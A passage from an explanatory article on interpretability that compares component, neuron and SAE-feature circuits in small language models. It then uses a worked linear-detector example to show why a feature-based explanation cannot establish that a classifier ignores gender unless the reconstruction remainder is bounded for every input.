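| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% and 78.4% | 0.7 and 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% and 4.5% | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large components are consistent, but they explain little about any one task because different tasks mostly use the same components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. Some of that variation is expected, since two science questions can require different facts. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits but only slightly more consistent.

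To confirm that a circuit matters, Li and Subramani compared its removal with the removal of random parts of the same kind and number:

necessity = (accuracy without the random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

Removing enough of any model will damage it, so removing an important circuit should do more damage than removing random parts. Most circuits passed this test, but removing the component circuits for logic did little more damage than removing random parts, even though those circuits were highly consistent. Parts can therefore recur in nearly every example without being especially important to the task.

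The two ways of estimating importance also produced different component circuits for the same task, with only 23 percent of their combined parts in common. Circuits for two different tasks had 56 percent in common when both were analyzed with EAP-IG. To show that two tasks share a mechanism, a researcher would need to rule out that the overlap comes from the method.

### One explanation, two uses

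Suppose a detector labels a photograph "smiling" if its score is above zero. The head is linear, and an explanation divides the photograph's score of 4 as follows:

| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Raised corners of the mouth | 3.5 |
| Visible teeth | 2.0 |
| Blond hair | 1.0 |
| Constant | −2.0 |
| Remainder | −0.5 |

A developer suspects that the detector wrongly relies on blond hair. To check this, the developer only needs to show that hair has some effect on the score. Removing the blond-hair feature lowers the score from 4 to 3. Because the head is linear, the score would drop by the same amount whatever the remainder contained, so the developer doesn't need to know what is in it.

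The feature may respond to bright backgrounds as well as blond hair, so the developer does need to check its name by looking at when it fires in photographs like the ones the detector will process. Training a second SAE would show whether the effect depends on the random seed. The best confirmation is to change the hair color in some photographs and see whether the scores change. If they don't, the developer has lost only some time.

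Now suppose a company wants to state that the detector ignores gender. The explanation lists no gender feature, but that is not enough. Take two photographs that differ only in the person's gender, with activations h and h′. Each activation is a reconstruction plus a remainder, so the difference between the scores is

w·h − w·h′ = w·(ĥ − ĥ′) + w·(e − e′)

The company can calculate the first term from the features, but it has to check all of them because features with other names, such as hair length, may also contain gender information. Removing one gender feature and seeing no change would not rule out that the model uses gender, because a model can store gender redundantly, as BERT does.

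Even if every feature has the same value in both photographs, the second term can be large. Its size is at most

‖w‖ · (‖e‖ + ‖e′‖)

If w has length 2 and the remainders are up to 1.5 long, the scores can differ by up to 6. The detector could then give one person a score of 4 and the other a score of −2, and label only the first as smiling. Nothing in the list of features would reveal this. With a better dictionary whose remainders are never longer than 0.1, the scores could differ by at most 0.4. Gender information in the remainder could then change the sign of a score of 0.3, but not of a score of 4.

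The limit on the remainder's length has to hold for every photograph the claim covers, not just on average. If the remainder is tiny for most people but large for those wearing headscarves, its average length can be small even though the detector treats that group differently. Concept bottleneck models with a side channel have the same problem. With a Sidechannel Independence Score of 99 percent, the channel can still change the answer for one person in a hundred, and those people could all belong to the same group.

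The company could also test the claim directly by changing only the apparent gender in many photographs and comparing the scores. This test avoids the remainder problem because it uses the whole model. However, it covers only the photographs tested, and it is hard to change a person's apparent gender without changing anything else.

When the head isn't linear, the length of the remainder no longer gives a simple limit on how much the remainder can change the prediction, because later layers can amplify it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's bound doesn't provide such a limit either, because it applies to a language model's average loss on the correct token. A model could meet that bound and still respond to gender in many individual cases.
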